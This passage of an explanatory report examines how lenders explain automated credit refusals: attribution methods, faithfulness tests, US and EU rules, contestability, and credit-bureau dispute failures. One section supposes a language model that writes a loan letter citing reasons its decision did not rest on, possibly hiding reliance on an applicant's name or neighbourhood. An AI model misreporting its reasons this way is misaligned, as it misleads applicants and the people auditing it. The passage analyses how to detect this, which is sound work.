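| German credit data (1,000 people), logistic regression | 74.2% | 7.4% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, XGBoost | 68.2% | 11.8% | 99.1% | 99% |
| Give Me Some Credit (120,268 people), logistic regression | 72.4% | 15.6% | 46.8% | 27% |
| The same, XGBoost | 76.0% | 11.5% | 43.3% | 25% |

Cheon and colleagues call such lists "reasons without recourse". The third column of percentages includes many people whom no single reason could have helped, because they needed two changes or because the model would refuse them whatever they did, so the last column is a fairer measure of the method. Even by that measure, SHAP left out every useful reason for at least a quarter of the people who had one. The German dataset is small, and only 9 of its 36 factors can change, which probably explains some of its very poor results. LIME, another popular method,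 did worse than SHAP in four of the six cases. Dropping unchangeable factors such as age before choosing the top four helped, but 31% to 80% of refused people still got no useful reason.

These are the researchers' own models and lists, so the percentages may not match those for notices that lenders send. The researchers also made the generous assumption that a person can make any change that isn't impossible for everyone.

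Their alternative is the responsiveness score, the share of possible changes to one factor that would lead to approval. For a person with data *x* and a factor *j*,

*μⱼ*(*x*) = Pr( *f*(*x* + *a*) = approval | *a* ∈ *Aⱼ*(*x*) ),

where *f* is the model and *Aⱼ*(*x*) is the set of changes the person could make to that factor, including any knock-on effects on other factors. In the paper's example, a model refuses a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve her with two loans or none, but not with one, so two of the three possible changes work and the score for loans is 2/3. Finding a guarantor would always work, which gives a score of 1. Age scores 0, since she can't change it.

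A lender could compute these scores for any model, and they are clearly better than Shapley values for telling people how to qualify. But they can't replace the list of principal reasons. Cheon and colleagues would withhold explanations from people who have no way to qualify and alert developers or regulators instead. Under this approach, only 41% of applicants refused by the logistic regression on the home-equity data would get any reasons. Regulation B gives all of them a right to reasons, and those who can never qualify have perhaps the strongest interest in knowing why. A lender could send everyone the principal reasons and add a separate list of changes that would help them qualify.

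Naming a useful factor may still mislead an applicant who doesn't know which way to change it. In a further test with XGBoost, Cheon and colleagues found an applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 whom the model would approve only if that income fell by at least 581. Another applicant was using 99% of her available credit, and the model would have approved her at 66% but not at 55%. Fewer than 7% of the standard explanations in this test named even one factor that the person could change in the expected direction and, past some threshold, rely on for approval.

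An applicant who reads "monthly income" in a notice will assume that her income was too low. If the lender had to write "income too high", she would see that something was wrong with the model, and hopefully the lender would too. Lenders do not have to say how a factor counted, so some errors that this detail would expose go unnoticed.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, explain why even a list of reasons with directions and amounts can mislead an applicant. They identify four assumptions behind such explanations, one of which is that a change in a factor corresponds to something a person can do. Ruth might raise her income by taking a better-paid job, but that would reset her time in the job, and the lender might refuse her again. If she waited for a raise, her income and her time in the job would both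 increase, and she might need less extra income than the lender had told her.

Lenders also assume that they can compare changes in unlike factors. A lender may treat $5,000 more income and six more months in a job as equally large changes because they are equally common in its data, although one may be far harder for Ruth than the other. Lenders assume that their advice affects only the decision at hand, although following it could harm other parts of the applicant's life. Finally, they assume that the model won't change before she reapplies, that improving a favorable factor always helps, and that the outcome is a plain yes or no. The applicant with an income of 4,100 shows how the assumption about favorable factors can fail.

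Lenders could meet some of these objections by learning more about each applicant's circumstances, but Barocas and colleagues point out that the applicant must then give up more privacy to get advice that suits her.

### Is the stated reason the real one?

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents how the model behaved in a particular case. The commentary requires much the same of a notice, so an auditor needs a way to test whether a notice is faithful. The available tests give conflicting results. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) attributes the conflict to the explanations, which don't specify exactly what they claim about the model.

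Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has a recent bankruptcy or an unpaid court judgment, and an applicant with both receives a notice that names only the bankruptcy. A test called comprehensiveness removes the named reason and measures how far the case for refusal weakens. The notice scores badly because the judgment alone is still enough for a refusal. A test called sufficiency keeps only the named reason and checks whether the case for refusal holds up. The notice scores well because the bankruptcy alone is also enough. Both tests work as intended, but comprehensiveness measures whether the refusal depended on the bankruptcy, while sufficiency measures whether the bankruptcy was enough to cause it.

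Shanklin and colleagues show that these two tests, and a third that checks whether importance scores predict the size of each change, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They then write eight tests in one form:

faithfulness = 𝒜 over *ω* ~ *ν* of ℓ(*ω*).

Here *ν* determines which altered versions of the application (*ω*) the test uses, ℓ scores how well the model's response to each one fits the explanation, and 𝒜 combines the scores, usually by averaging. An auditor has to justify the choice of *ν*, ℓ and 𝒜 by the explanation's purpose, since accuracy alone doesn't determine which to use.

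This is persuasive, but in practice a lender that can choose among tests can pick one its notices pass. Barocas and colleagues raise a similar worry about the reasons themselves, because a firm that decides what to disclose can do so in its own interest. A regulator could reduce the risk by making lenders declare their test and comparison applicant before they see the results.

Shanklin and colleagues apply their analysis to a procedure that Wells Fargo researchers proposed for adverse action notices. The bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure groups related data into factors, computes their Shapley values against an approved comparison profile and reports the factors with the largest values. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated it with a favourable profile at the 75th percentile on every measure, much like the strong applicant in Ruth's table. Shanklin and colleagues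 argue for a profile close to the approval threshold, because the applicant needs to know why she didn't qualify. The commentary's first method also supports this choice, and the bank's procedure allows it.

They find no equally clear answer for factors that work together. In their example, a short credit history and high card use raise the log-odds of default, a measure of risk, by 4, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each factor in the pair, so a notice that gives two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting the card-use figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If that figure was misreported, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

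Ranking each factor by the effect of changing it alone fails in the bankruptcy case, because removing either problem leaves the refusal in place and both would score zero. No single ranking handles both cases well. A lender could keep the Shapley list and separately flag any entry whose correction alone would reverse the decision. The commentary discourages lists of more than four reasons but does not forbid them, and a short request to check particular figures would be easy to understand.

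### The rules since 2025

US regulators at first stressed that AI models could fit the existing rules. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook, the CFPB said in an early blog post that a lender may list a factor even when its connection with credit risk is unclear to the applicant. The CFPB then took a firmer line in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) confirmed that the duty to give accurate reasons applied in full to decisions based on complex algorithms. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) told lenders not to rely on the checklist in the agency's sample forms when its reasons did not accurately or specifically identify why they had refused someone.

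CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, when the agency withdrew 67 documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency said it would issue guidance only where necessary and where this reduced the burden on firms, and that it was cutting back its enforcement. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

The duty remains in place after the withdrawal because the circulars mostly restated binding text. The commentary still requires accurate reasons, and CFPB states in an appendix to Regulation B that a lender does not satisfy the rule if the reasons on its form are not the factors it actually used. A lender that selects the closest listed reason instead of the actual one is therefore still breaking the rule, as it was in 2023, though it is less likely to face action from the regulator. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) has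 advised lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

A larger change came with a new version of Regulation B, in force since 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, lists three main changes. The rule removes the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral practice that harmed one group more than others. It also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. Shanklin and colleagues note that the rule does not change the notice requirements or the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex.

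Ruth therefore has the same right to reasons as before, but one use of those reasons is weaker. If lenders refused many applicants from one ethnic group because of "length of residence", their notices could once have supported a claim under the effects test. The CFPB now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows no such claim. A separate May 2026 rule, described in CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, dropped the reasons for refusal from the data that lenders must collect on small-business loans, which will make such patterns harder for outsiders to find.

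The courts may still reverse the July changes. One suit is pending in Washington, D.C., and the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community-development group filed another on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

### Gaming and trade secrets

Lenders continue to object to giving more precise reasons because applicants could use them to game the model and competitors could use them to copy it. Barocas and colleagues say that one attraction of short lists of factors is that they protect against both, since the lender does not disclose the rest of the model.

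The trade-secret objection to the notices that the law now requires is weak. A rival who obtained Ruth's notice would learn the names of four factors, most of which any lender would guess, but not their weights. Exact advice about what would have changed the decision reveals more. If a lender's score were a weighted sum of five figures, a rival could generally work out all the weights, relative to the pass mark, from five statements of the form "we would have approved you with $5,000 more income", each made to a different applicant. A complex model would take far more statements, but Barocas and colleagues warn that a lender that offers many varied explanations, or a tool for trying out changes, may eventually reveal its model.

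Whether applicants can game a stated reason depends on what the factor measures. If Ruth reads "card balances" and pays off her debt, she has become a better risk and the notice has served its purpose. If she moves the debt to a lender that does not report to the credit bureaus, her score improves but her risk stays the same. The lender can rely more on factors that are hard to improve without reducing risk, such as a record of paying on time. The objection is therefore partly to the lender's choice of factors.

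Neither objection justifies vaguer reasons than the current ones, or is a good argument against saying whether a factor was too high or too low, since "balances too high" reveals almost nothing to a competitor. Both are stronger arguments against disclosing exact cut-offs and allowing unlimited what-if queries. Gaming is a much more serious problem in fraud control, where the person asking for reasons may be a thief looking for a way past the software.

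### Reasons written by a language model

A lender could also have a language model read Ruth's whole file, make the decision and write the notice. The notice would probably be clearer than a list of four factors. But the commentary requires it to describe the factors actually considered, and the model can write a plausible paragraph about card balances whether or not they affected the decision.

The lender can test the stated reason by changing the file. Suppose the model refuses Ruth in 95 of 100 runs, and the letter lists her card balances as the reason. The lender edits the file to show low balances, and the model still refuses her in 93 runs. It then removes a six-month gap in her employment, and refusals fall to 12. These results would be strong evidence that the letter was wrong and that the gap was the main reason. The lender should run the same test on facts that ought not to matter,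 such as her name or neighbourhood, because a model that relied on them could easily omit them from the letter.

The comprehensiveness and sufficiency measures already apply this method to text by deleting words and checking the model's output. The method is less reliable for a loan file than for a scorecard. Ruth's balances may also appear in her bank statements and in a caseworker's notes, so editing them in one place may leave the information in another. The edited file may also differ from anything the model normally receives, a problem that Shanklin and colleagues mention for tests that remove data. The main difficulty is that a long file contains thousands of details to check, including her turns of phrase, while a five-factor scorecard has only five.

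So a lender can often show that a reason written by a language model is false, and it can gather evidence that a stated factor mattered. Showing that the letter includes all the principal reasons is much harder. In 2026, Shanklin and colleagues found no single right way to test even simpler explanations, which consist of a score for each factor or a selection of the parts of the input that mattered. A paragraph of free text is vaguer than either, so the tester must first decide what it means.

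Any later check depends on records. Lenders must generally keep the information from a consumer's application for 25 months after notifying the applicant, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook. To rerun a language model's decision, an auditor would also need the exact version of the model, its instructions and the file as the model received it. A lender that updates its model every few weeks without keeping the old versions can prove little about a refusal from last year.

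A safer design would use the language model only to extract facts from the file, such as income and months in work, and enter them in fixed fields. A scorecard would then make the decision, and the lender would compute the reasons from the points lost. Ruth could check each extracted fact against her own papers. The language model could still put the reasons into plain English, provided that software checked its letter against the computed list. The lender would lose any predictive value the model could have found in the rest of the file, but that loss seems acceptable while nobody can reliably show what that value came from.

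## Giving people evidence they can use against a decision

Suppose Ruth's notice lists her card balances as the main reason for the refusal. She understands the reason, and the recorded balance is correct. On the day the credit bureau recorded it, she owed $4,600 on cards with a combined limit of $5,000. But $3,200 of that was travel costs, which her employer repaid a week later. Ruth thinks the lender has misjudged her, but she can't show it because she doesn't know what result the model would have given with her usual balance.

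Stewart argues that most rules on automated decisions give people an explanation but no evidence. He or she collected 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025 in which people or regulators challenged algorithmic decisions. Challengers who obtained at least some evidence of how the system behaved won 101 of 109 resolved cases, counting settlements of $50,000 or more as wins. Those who obtained none won 1 of 11 (1 of 13 in another of the paper's tables). Among those with evidence, the success rate was 94% whether the firm had given a detailed explanation or none.

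These figures don't show that evidence wins cases. As Stewart acknowledges, lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and people with strong cases may be more likely to get both evidence and a good result. Stewart also coded every case alone, and counted borderline cases as having partial evidence if the plaintiffs could make a specific, testable claim about the system. People with a strong case can often do that anyway. Still, all four cases in which people had a detailed explanation but no evidence failed, which is suggestive.

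### What "you would have been approved if…" can support

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the outcome, such as $5,000 more income. Firms can produce these explanations cheaply without revealing how the model works. Two of the 2026 papers conclude that they are a weak basis for challenging decisions, although researchers have often recommended them for that purpose.

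Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on the German credit data. It refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Something has certainly gone wrong, but the mistake could be the approval at 1,382, in which case the refusal was right. The researchers had deliberately let the model overfit, or learn the quirks of its training data. In a test, it was right about 68% of applicants, while approving everyone would have been right about 70%.

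Freiesleben and colleagues give a simple example. Suppose applicants' chance of repaying rises steadily from 0 to 1, and a lender means to approve everyone above 0.5. Its faulty model instead approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.2 learns that she would have got the loan at 0.25. She has found a real error, because the model should refuse someone at 0.25, but her own refusal was correct. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for two other popular kinds of explanation, which can expose errors near the applicant's case without showing that the decision about the applicant was wrong.

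Such an error may still be enough to get a decision reviewed. Huang and Grote define contestability as giving people information they can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked, and a serious possibility of error meets their standard for starting a review. The applicant who was refused 1,344 could reasonably ask for a review.

Huang and Grote argue that counterfactuals are most useful when they change a fact the firm is not allowed to consider, such as race. Even then, finding the right one can take many attempts. A model might reject a Black woman whom it would also have rejected as a white woman or a Black man, but would have accepted as a white man. With five protected characteristics and one alternative for each, there are 31 combinations of changes to check.

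The person also has to recognise which facts are relevant. Kyle Behm knew that he had bipolar disorder, but Huang and Grote suggest he might not have realised that it was relevant to a personality test. Even with a counterfactual about his test score, he would still have had to show that his illness explained the score and did not affect his work. Aisha's mortgage refusal may rest on a wrong debt-to-income ratio, and a counterfactual would expose such an error only by luck. The bank could instead show her its figures and ask whether they are right.

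### What the three papers would have firms disclose

Freiesleben and colleagues look for evidence that should lead a firm, by its own standards, to reverse its decision. They accept three kinds: proof that the data were wrong, relevant facts that the model did not use, and predictive multiplicity, where equally good models give different predictions for the same person.

To measure predictive multiplicity, a lender could train 100 models on the same data, all about equally accurate overall but differing in details such as their random starting points. Suppose 30 of them would approve Ruth and 70 would refuse her. Whichever decision her data really justify, at least 30 of the models get it wrong. A model drawn at random from this set therefore satisfies

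P(wrong about Ruth) ≥ min(share approving, share refusing) = 30%.

The split shows that Ruth's result depended heavily on arbitrary choices, which is a good reason for a closer look. It doesn't mean there is a 30% chance that her refusal was wrong, because the bound applies to a model drawn at random before anyone knows what it decided, and Ruth already knows that the lender's model refused her. Agreement among the models wouldn't prove the decision right either, because they could all have learned the same error from the same data. Freiesleben and colleagues would have the lender sample the models at random and without regard to the applicant, so that it can't pick ones that agree with its decision.

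Huang and Grote would let people put several questions of their own to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the field and has seen earlier challenges. They compare the case worker to a doctor who asks a patient with headaches about changes in her daily life, because the patient may know all the facts without knowing which one matters.

Stewart proposes giving people "evidentiary rights" to verify the data, compare their treatment with that of similar people, and test the system. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, a person could ask to submit up to 50 altered versions of their file to the same version of the model. If the result changed enough, the firm would have to justify the difference, but not reverse its decision. In Stewart's example, a hiring system scores Maria, who is 58, at 0.42 against a pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011,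 her score rises to 0.71. When she changes her name instead, it rises to 0.58.

| | Freiesleben and colleagues | Huang and Grote | Stewart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data on file | Disclose | Show to the person and ask whether they are right | Disclose, so that the person can verify them |
| Uncertainty | Report how far equally good models disagree | Useful, but no set form | Give a confidence interval with each test |
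| Treatment of similar people | Not required | Not required | Provide comparable cases or overall patterns |
| Tests of altered inputs | A limited number, chosen by the person | A limited number, chosen by the person | Up to 50, of which a standard set uses 10 to 15 and the person chooses the rest |
| Help | Not specified | Case workers | Plain-language reports and publicly funded testers |

All three papers propose letting the person choose what to test, which is the biggest change from current practice. Freiesleben and colleagues want evidence strong enough to reverse a decision, while the other two papers require only enough evidence to make the firm review or justify its decision. The lower standard seems more realistic for someone working alone.

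### Ruth's refusal, item by item

Suppose the lender gives Ruth everything on this list. She can check **the data on file** herself in a few minutes. Every entry is correct, but she notices that the lender used her card balance from a single day.

**A test of altered inputs** is the most useful evidence for her. She enters her usual balance of $1,400, and her score rises from 140 to 183, just above the pass mark of 180. On the simple scorecard described earlier, the same change would have left her well below 180, so she would have known to drop that argument. She can run this test without help if the lender provides a clear form.

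Ruth then sends the lender a payslip that shows the repayment. The lender might correctly reply that its model learned from single-day balances, so its estimate for people who owe 92% of their limit already allows for some of those debts being temporary. But the payslip shows that Ruth's debt was temporary.

Freiesleben and colleagues point out that a firm usually has no model for evaluating new kinds of evidence, so the person has to explain why it matters and negotiate. Ruth largely avoids this problem because her payslip bears on a figure that the model already uses. If she had sent a landlord's reference, a human reviewer would have had to decide how much it should count, because no test could have measured that.

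**The uncertainty figure** is easy to read but hard to evaluate. Ruth can tell the lender that 30 of its 100 models would have approved her, but she would need an expert to check that the models were equally accurate and that the lender had chosen them fairly.

**The comparison with similar people** also calls for an expert or a representative. Suppose the lender approved 51 of 60 applicants who resembled Ruth but had low card balances, and only 3 of 40 who resembled her and had high ones. These figures support her claim that the balance was decisive. The lender also seems to have treated people with high balances alike, so she has no obvious complaint of unequal treatment. But the lender decided who counted as similar, and a different definition could change the figures.

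A representative would also know to run tests that Ruth might not think of, such as changing her name or neighbourhood. Stewart would include these changes in a standard set of tests that runs automatically when someone asks for testing. This seems better than relying on each applicant to suspect discrimination.

### What European law requires

The leading European ruling on such disclosures is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment had rated her not creditworthy. When she asked how it had reached that rating, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that implied very good credit and said it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". It claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest.

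An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the company disclosed nothing more. A second court, in Vienna, then asked an expert what CK would need. The expert listed CK's data, the formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert added a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the answers. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) required.

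The Court of Justice held that people subject to a fully automated decision have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. They must be able to understand which of their data the system used, even if the system is complex. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so a firm can't meet this duty by handing over a formula or describing every step. CK also has a separate right to check that the data are correct. If her actual assessment differed from the one she received, Dun & Bradstreet must explain the difference.

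If a firm believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied people access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that EU law doesn't allow this.

The ruling clearly helps people like CK, but it falls well short of giving them a right to evidence. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have altered the result. It didn't say who should choose the change. If Dun & Bradstreet may choose it, CK could receive an accurate counterfactual that is useless for a challenge. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR can also support access to tests and to figures on predictive multiplicity. This reading is plausible because the Court held that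 the main purpose of the explanation is to let people contest the decision, but the Court has not adopted it.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. People have this right when a firm or public body bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It can therefore cover a credit refusal even if a loan officer made the final decision. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes credit scoring but excludes fraud detection, so Ruth could use this right against the lender but not against her bank's card block. The right does not entitle her to run tests or see comparable cases.

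The date from which people can rely on Article 86 is open to argument. The EU AI Act's *Article 113* originally set a general start date of 2 August 2026, which covered Article 86, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed part of the Act. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay applies to the first three sections of Chapter III, which now take effect on 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) confirms that the general date has not moved. On the plain wording, the right has therefore applied since August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that the right covers no systems until December 2027. A firm would be wise to comply now, but applicants can't yet be sure of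 defeating that argument.

### What disclosure costs

Comparisons with similar people pose the greatest risk to other people's privacy. Even without names, a list of applicants with their incomes, debts and results could identify somebody in a small town. Freiesleben and colleagues prefer invented comparison cases to real ones partly for this reason. Totals for groups of reasonable size are safer, and a regulator can examine individual records where totals aren't enough. Tests carry a smaller risk, though somebody who runs enough of them may be able to infer sensitive information.

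Stewart argues that a limit of 50 tests would prevent people from mapping the model to game it. That may be true of a complex model, but not of a scorecard. Suppose a scorecard has five factors, each with six bands that earn different points, and the applicant knows where the bands begin and end. One test gives her a starting score, and five more for each factor show how each of the other bands changes it. After 26 tests, she can work out the result for any application.

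The lender could reveal less by answering only "approved" or "refused", but then Maria would have learned nothing from her test with a different name, which raised her score to 0.58, still just below the pass mark. A lender could instead show scores but limit each applicant to perhaps ten tests, and let a representative run more under a duty of confidentiality. For fraud detection, Stewart would give access only through licensed representatives.

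A firm could also cheat by making its system behave well in tests while it continues to discriminate in real decisions, as some carmakers did with emissions tests. Stewart proposes unannounced audits with unfamiliar test cases, and penalties for treating tests differently from real decisions.

Trade secrets justify limits on who sees the formula, but they are a poor reason to refuse all disclosure. Ruth's best evidence is her own data and one test result, and a competitor would learn little from either. The Court's solution, sending disputed material to an authority, is sensible in principle but slow. In CK's case, which concerned a €10 phone contract, more than five years passed between the Austrian court's decision in CK's favour and the ruling in Luxembourg.

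The cost of producing the evidence also depends on the model. Retraining a scorecard 100 times costs little, but almost no firm could afford to do the same with a large language model. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that it may be questionable whether a firm that can't support challenges should automate the decision at all. That is reasonable for mortgages but probably too strict for a €10 contract, where the firm could accept a deposit or offer a prepaid plan instead.

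Finally, firms may produce **disclosures that nobody reads**. The Vienna expert's list would have helped another expert, but few phone customers could use a formula and a year of scores. None of the three papers reports a trial with people who had been refused, so it is unclear how many would run a test or understand the result. A lender could help by putting the few entries that mattered most on the first page, asking whether each is correct and typical, and keeping the technical material for representatives who request it. Ruth would then have seen "card balance: $4,600" and known at once what to send.

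## Investigating a disputed record: credit reports

Ruth still has her namesake's debt on her credit report, and testing the lender's model won't remove it. If she disputes the entry, US law requires the credit bureau to reinvestigate it, although the debt collector that reported the debt holds the original account. The bureaus handle millions of disputes a year, mostly with software, so their track record is probably the best evidence of how automated investigation works at scale.

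### One dispute from filing to letter

Suppose the entry is a $2,300 collection account, and Ruth disputes it on the bureau's website. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) against Equifax describes the usual path for such a dispute:

1. Ruth selects the debt, picks a description of the problem from a menu and uploads her documents.
2. Software converts her choice into one or two numeric codes. If she had phoned or written, a member of staff would have chosen the codes.
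3. The bureau sends the collector an electronic form with the codes, any short note and her documents. The form travels through e-OSCAR, a platform that Equifax owns jointly with three other bureaus.
4. The collector replies with a two-digit code, which tells the bureau to keep the entry, change it or delete it. It can supply corrected account data, but it has no way to explain its answer.
5. The bureau's software updates her file to match.
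6. The software generates a letter with the result.

Under the U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*, Ruth pays nothing for the investigation. The bureau has five business days to notify the collector and must pass on all relevant information she has provided. It must finish within 30 days of receiving the dispute, or 45 if she sends further relevant information in the meantime. It then has five business days to tell her the result. If the collector does not answer in time, the bureau must delete the entry as unverifiable, so the firm that delays loses, as with late decisions on credit-card disputes.

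A bureau can decline to investigate a dispute that it reasonably considers frivolous or irrelevant. It must then tell the person why, and what information it would need to investigate.

The dispute process is reasonably fast. According to the Federal Trade Commission and Federal Reserve Board's *Report to Congress on the Fair Credit Reporting Act Dispute Process* (2006), in July 2004 furnishers using e-OSCAR answered 51% of one bureau's disputes within ten days and 94% within 28 days. Even consumer groups that criticised the system told the two agencies that speed was generally not the problem.

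### What the regulator found at Equifax

Equifax settled with the CFPB in January 2025 and agreed to pay a $15 million penalty. The agency found failings going back to at least October 2017 in Equifax's dispute process, which handled about 765,000 disputes a month. Equifax neither admitted nor denied the findings, and no court has tested them.

The first failing was the menu for people who filed online. They could choose only from ready-made descriptions that covered less than a quarter of Equifax's internal codes, and they got little guidance on which to pick. Staff who handled phone calls and letters could use more codes, but Equifax's procedures steered them towards a few generic ones. Online users rarely filled in the field for extra detail, since Equifax didn't tell them what would help, and staff notes in that field were sometimes cryptic or garbled. Ruth's explanation that the collector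 has confused her with a namesake might therefore reach the collector as a code for "not his/hers".

The CFPB found that Equifax's staff did not review most of the documents people uploaded, in breach of the company's own policy. When staff did review a document, they generally required it to show the person's name, address and full account number, and in some cases the furnisher's letterhead. They rejected otherwise reliable documents that gave only part of the account number. Equifax did not publish these criteria or tell people when or why their proof had failed, so someone whose letter lacked a few digits could easily have sent the same letter again.

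In the vast majority of disputes, Equifax accepted the furnisher's answer without review, even when it held documents that contradicted the answer. Automated rules caught some illogical answers and missed others. Equifax also had no process for considering whether a furnisher was often wrong.

An unexamined answer can be worthless as evidence. Suppose half of the people who deny owing a debt are right. A collector that only checks whether the account exists in its own records will answer "accurate" just as often when the person is right as when she is wrong, so its answer leaves the chance that she is right at 50%. Now suppose the collector compares her date of birth and signature with the original application. It confirms 95% of the debts that really belong to the person and, by mistake, 10% of those that don't. After it answers "accurate", the chance that she is right is

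(0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 10%.

The bureau receives the same two digits in both cases and can't tell which check the collector made.

In some letters, Equifax told people both that it had verified the disputed information as accurate and that it had deleted it. The letters did not show the entry before and after the dispute, so people had to find any change themselves. Between February 2022 and May 2023, Equifax told about 250,000 people that investigations were still in progress when they had already finished.

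If somebody disputed the same item more than twice in 90 days, Equifax presumed the later disputes frivolous unless they contained new information, even though a person who gets a wrong answer has good reason to try again. Equifax had no adequate way to check whether the first investigation had failed because of its own mistake. The rule was hardest on people who had sent conclusive proof the first time, because if nobody had read it, they had nothing new to add.

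A deleted item could return even after a successful dispute. The law forbids a bureau to restore one unless the furnisher certifies that it is complete and accurate, and the bureau must tell the person within five business days of restoring it. Equifax generally blocked a returning entry only if certain fields matched the deleted one almost exactly. If the collector sold the namesake's debt to another firm, the new firm's entry might not match, and the debt could reappear on Ruth's report. Equifax had no code for complaints about returning items, so it would have handled hers as though she had never won the first dispute.

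### Defects that were already known in 2006

Congress had asked the two agencies in 2003 to study how well the dispute process worked. Their report contains early versions of most of the complaints against Equifax.

| | 2006 report to Congress | 2025 Equifax order |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the problem | 26 codes; some lenders said that 30–40% of disputes arrived under a catch-all code | Online menu covered less than a quarter of the codes; staff favoured generic ones |
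| The person's documents | Bureaus generally did not forward them | The form to the furnisher could include them, but Equifax's staff left most uploads unread |
| Checking the furnisher's answer | Consumer groups said that bureaus "parrot" furnishers; the industry disagreed | Equifax accepted the vast majority of answers without review |
| Explaining the answer | Mortgage lenders asked for a way to add comments | Still only a two-digit code and corrected data |
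| Deleted items that return | In a survey, 13% of people who had got an item removed said it came back | Loose matching let items return, especially under a new furnisher |

The clearest improvement is that e-OSCAR can now forward documents, which the bureaus' trade association called of "questionable" viability in April 2006. Nobody seems to have acted on the request for a comments field in nearly twenty years, although it came from the industry's own side and would have cost little.

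The Federal Trade Commission and Federal Reserve Board found the evidence inconclusive and recommended no new legislation, partly because a set of reforms from 2003 was still taking effect. The outcome figures they had were hard to interpret. In the first five months of 2004, furnishers had the bureaus change the entry in 54% of e-OSCAR disputes, delete it in 18% and leave it alone in 22%. The bureaus deleted the entry in the remaining 6% because the furnisher didn't answer in time. The trade association pointed out that a change might only be a routine update, such as a newer balance, so anywhere from 24% to 78% of disputes may have given people what they wanted.

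Better figures would separate corrections from updates. They would also include an independent check of a sample of the disputes that furnishers rejected, since counting outcomes can't show which outcomes were right.

### The case against Experian

Equifax may not be unusual. The CFPB sued Experian on 7 January 2025, making very similar allegations. In CFPB's *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, the agency accuses Experian of routinely passing disputes to furnishers and adopting their answers, even when it had evidence that a furnisher was unreliable, and of letting deleted debts return when a new firm reported them. Experian denies the allegations and says it investigates every dispute thoroughly.

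The case has moved slowly. Bloomberg Law's *Experian Must Face Biden-Era Suit Over Consumer Data Disputes* (2025) reports that in May 2025 the judge found the CFPB had adequately alleged faulty intake and incomplete records, but dismissed some claims as too late. The CFPB amended its complaint twice, and in October 2025 the judge rejected Experian's latest attempt to have claims dismissed. In January 2026 she struck out some of Experian's defences and allowed others. The two sides were still gathering evidence in mid-2026, so the court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

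### Thirty-two seconds per item

Staffing explains much of this. The news organisation ProPublica (2026) reports that in 2021 TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes, which covered 38 million items. That is about 222,000 items per worker, or about 32 seconds per item in a 2,000-hour working year if people had handled them all. Presumably software handled most of them. TransUnion says it has since added staff but would not say how many.

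At ten minutes per item, those 171 workers could have properly examined about two million items a year, or 5% of the total. TransUnion would have needed about 3,200 people to examine all 38 million.

A bureau that won't hire thousands of investigators must choose carefully which 5% of disputes to investigate. The best candidates are disputes where the person's documents contradict the furnisher's answer, or where the person has come back after an earlier refusal. Many repeat disputes will be baseless, but others will stem from the bureau's own mistakes. Equifax's policy made repeat disputes the least likely to be reviewed afresh.

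### Rebecca Sheppard's student loan

The case of Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant, shows how several of these failures can combine. Her credit reports listed her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan, and her score fell by about 85 points. She had planned to move with her disabled father to a more accessible home, but she could not qualify to buy one with the loan on her file.

In June 2025 Sheppard disputed the debt through a CFPB complaint. All three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt as hers, but did not address her documents. In December she sent another dispute by certified mail, this time with a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she was not responsible for the loan. TransUnion replied with a postcard saying it did not believe the dispute had come from her. She sued all three bureaus in January 2026.

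ProPublica tells the story mainly from Sheppard's side because the bureaus would not discuss her case. TransUnion said in general terms that it needs "sufficient documentation and clear instruction" before it can change a furnisher's data. But it is hard to think of better documentation than a letter from the person who manages the loan. A bureau employee could probably have ruled out a forgery and settled the matter by phoning the account manager on an independently obtained number.

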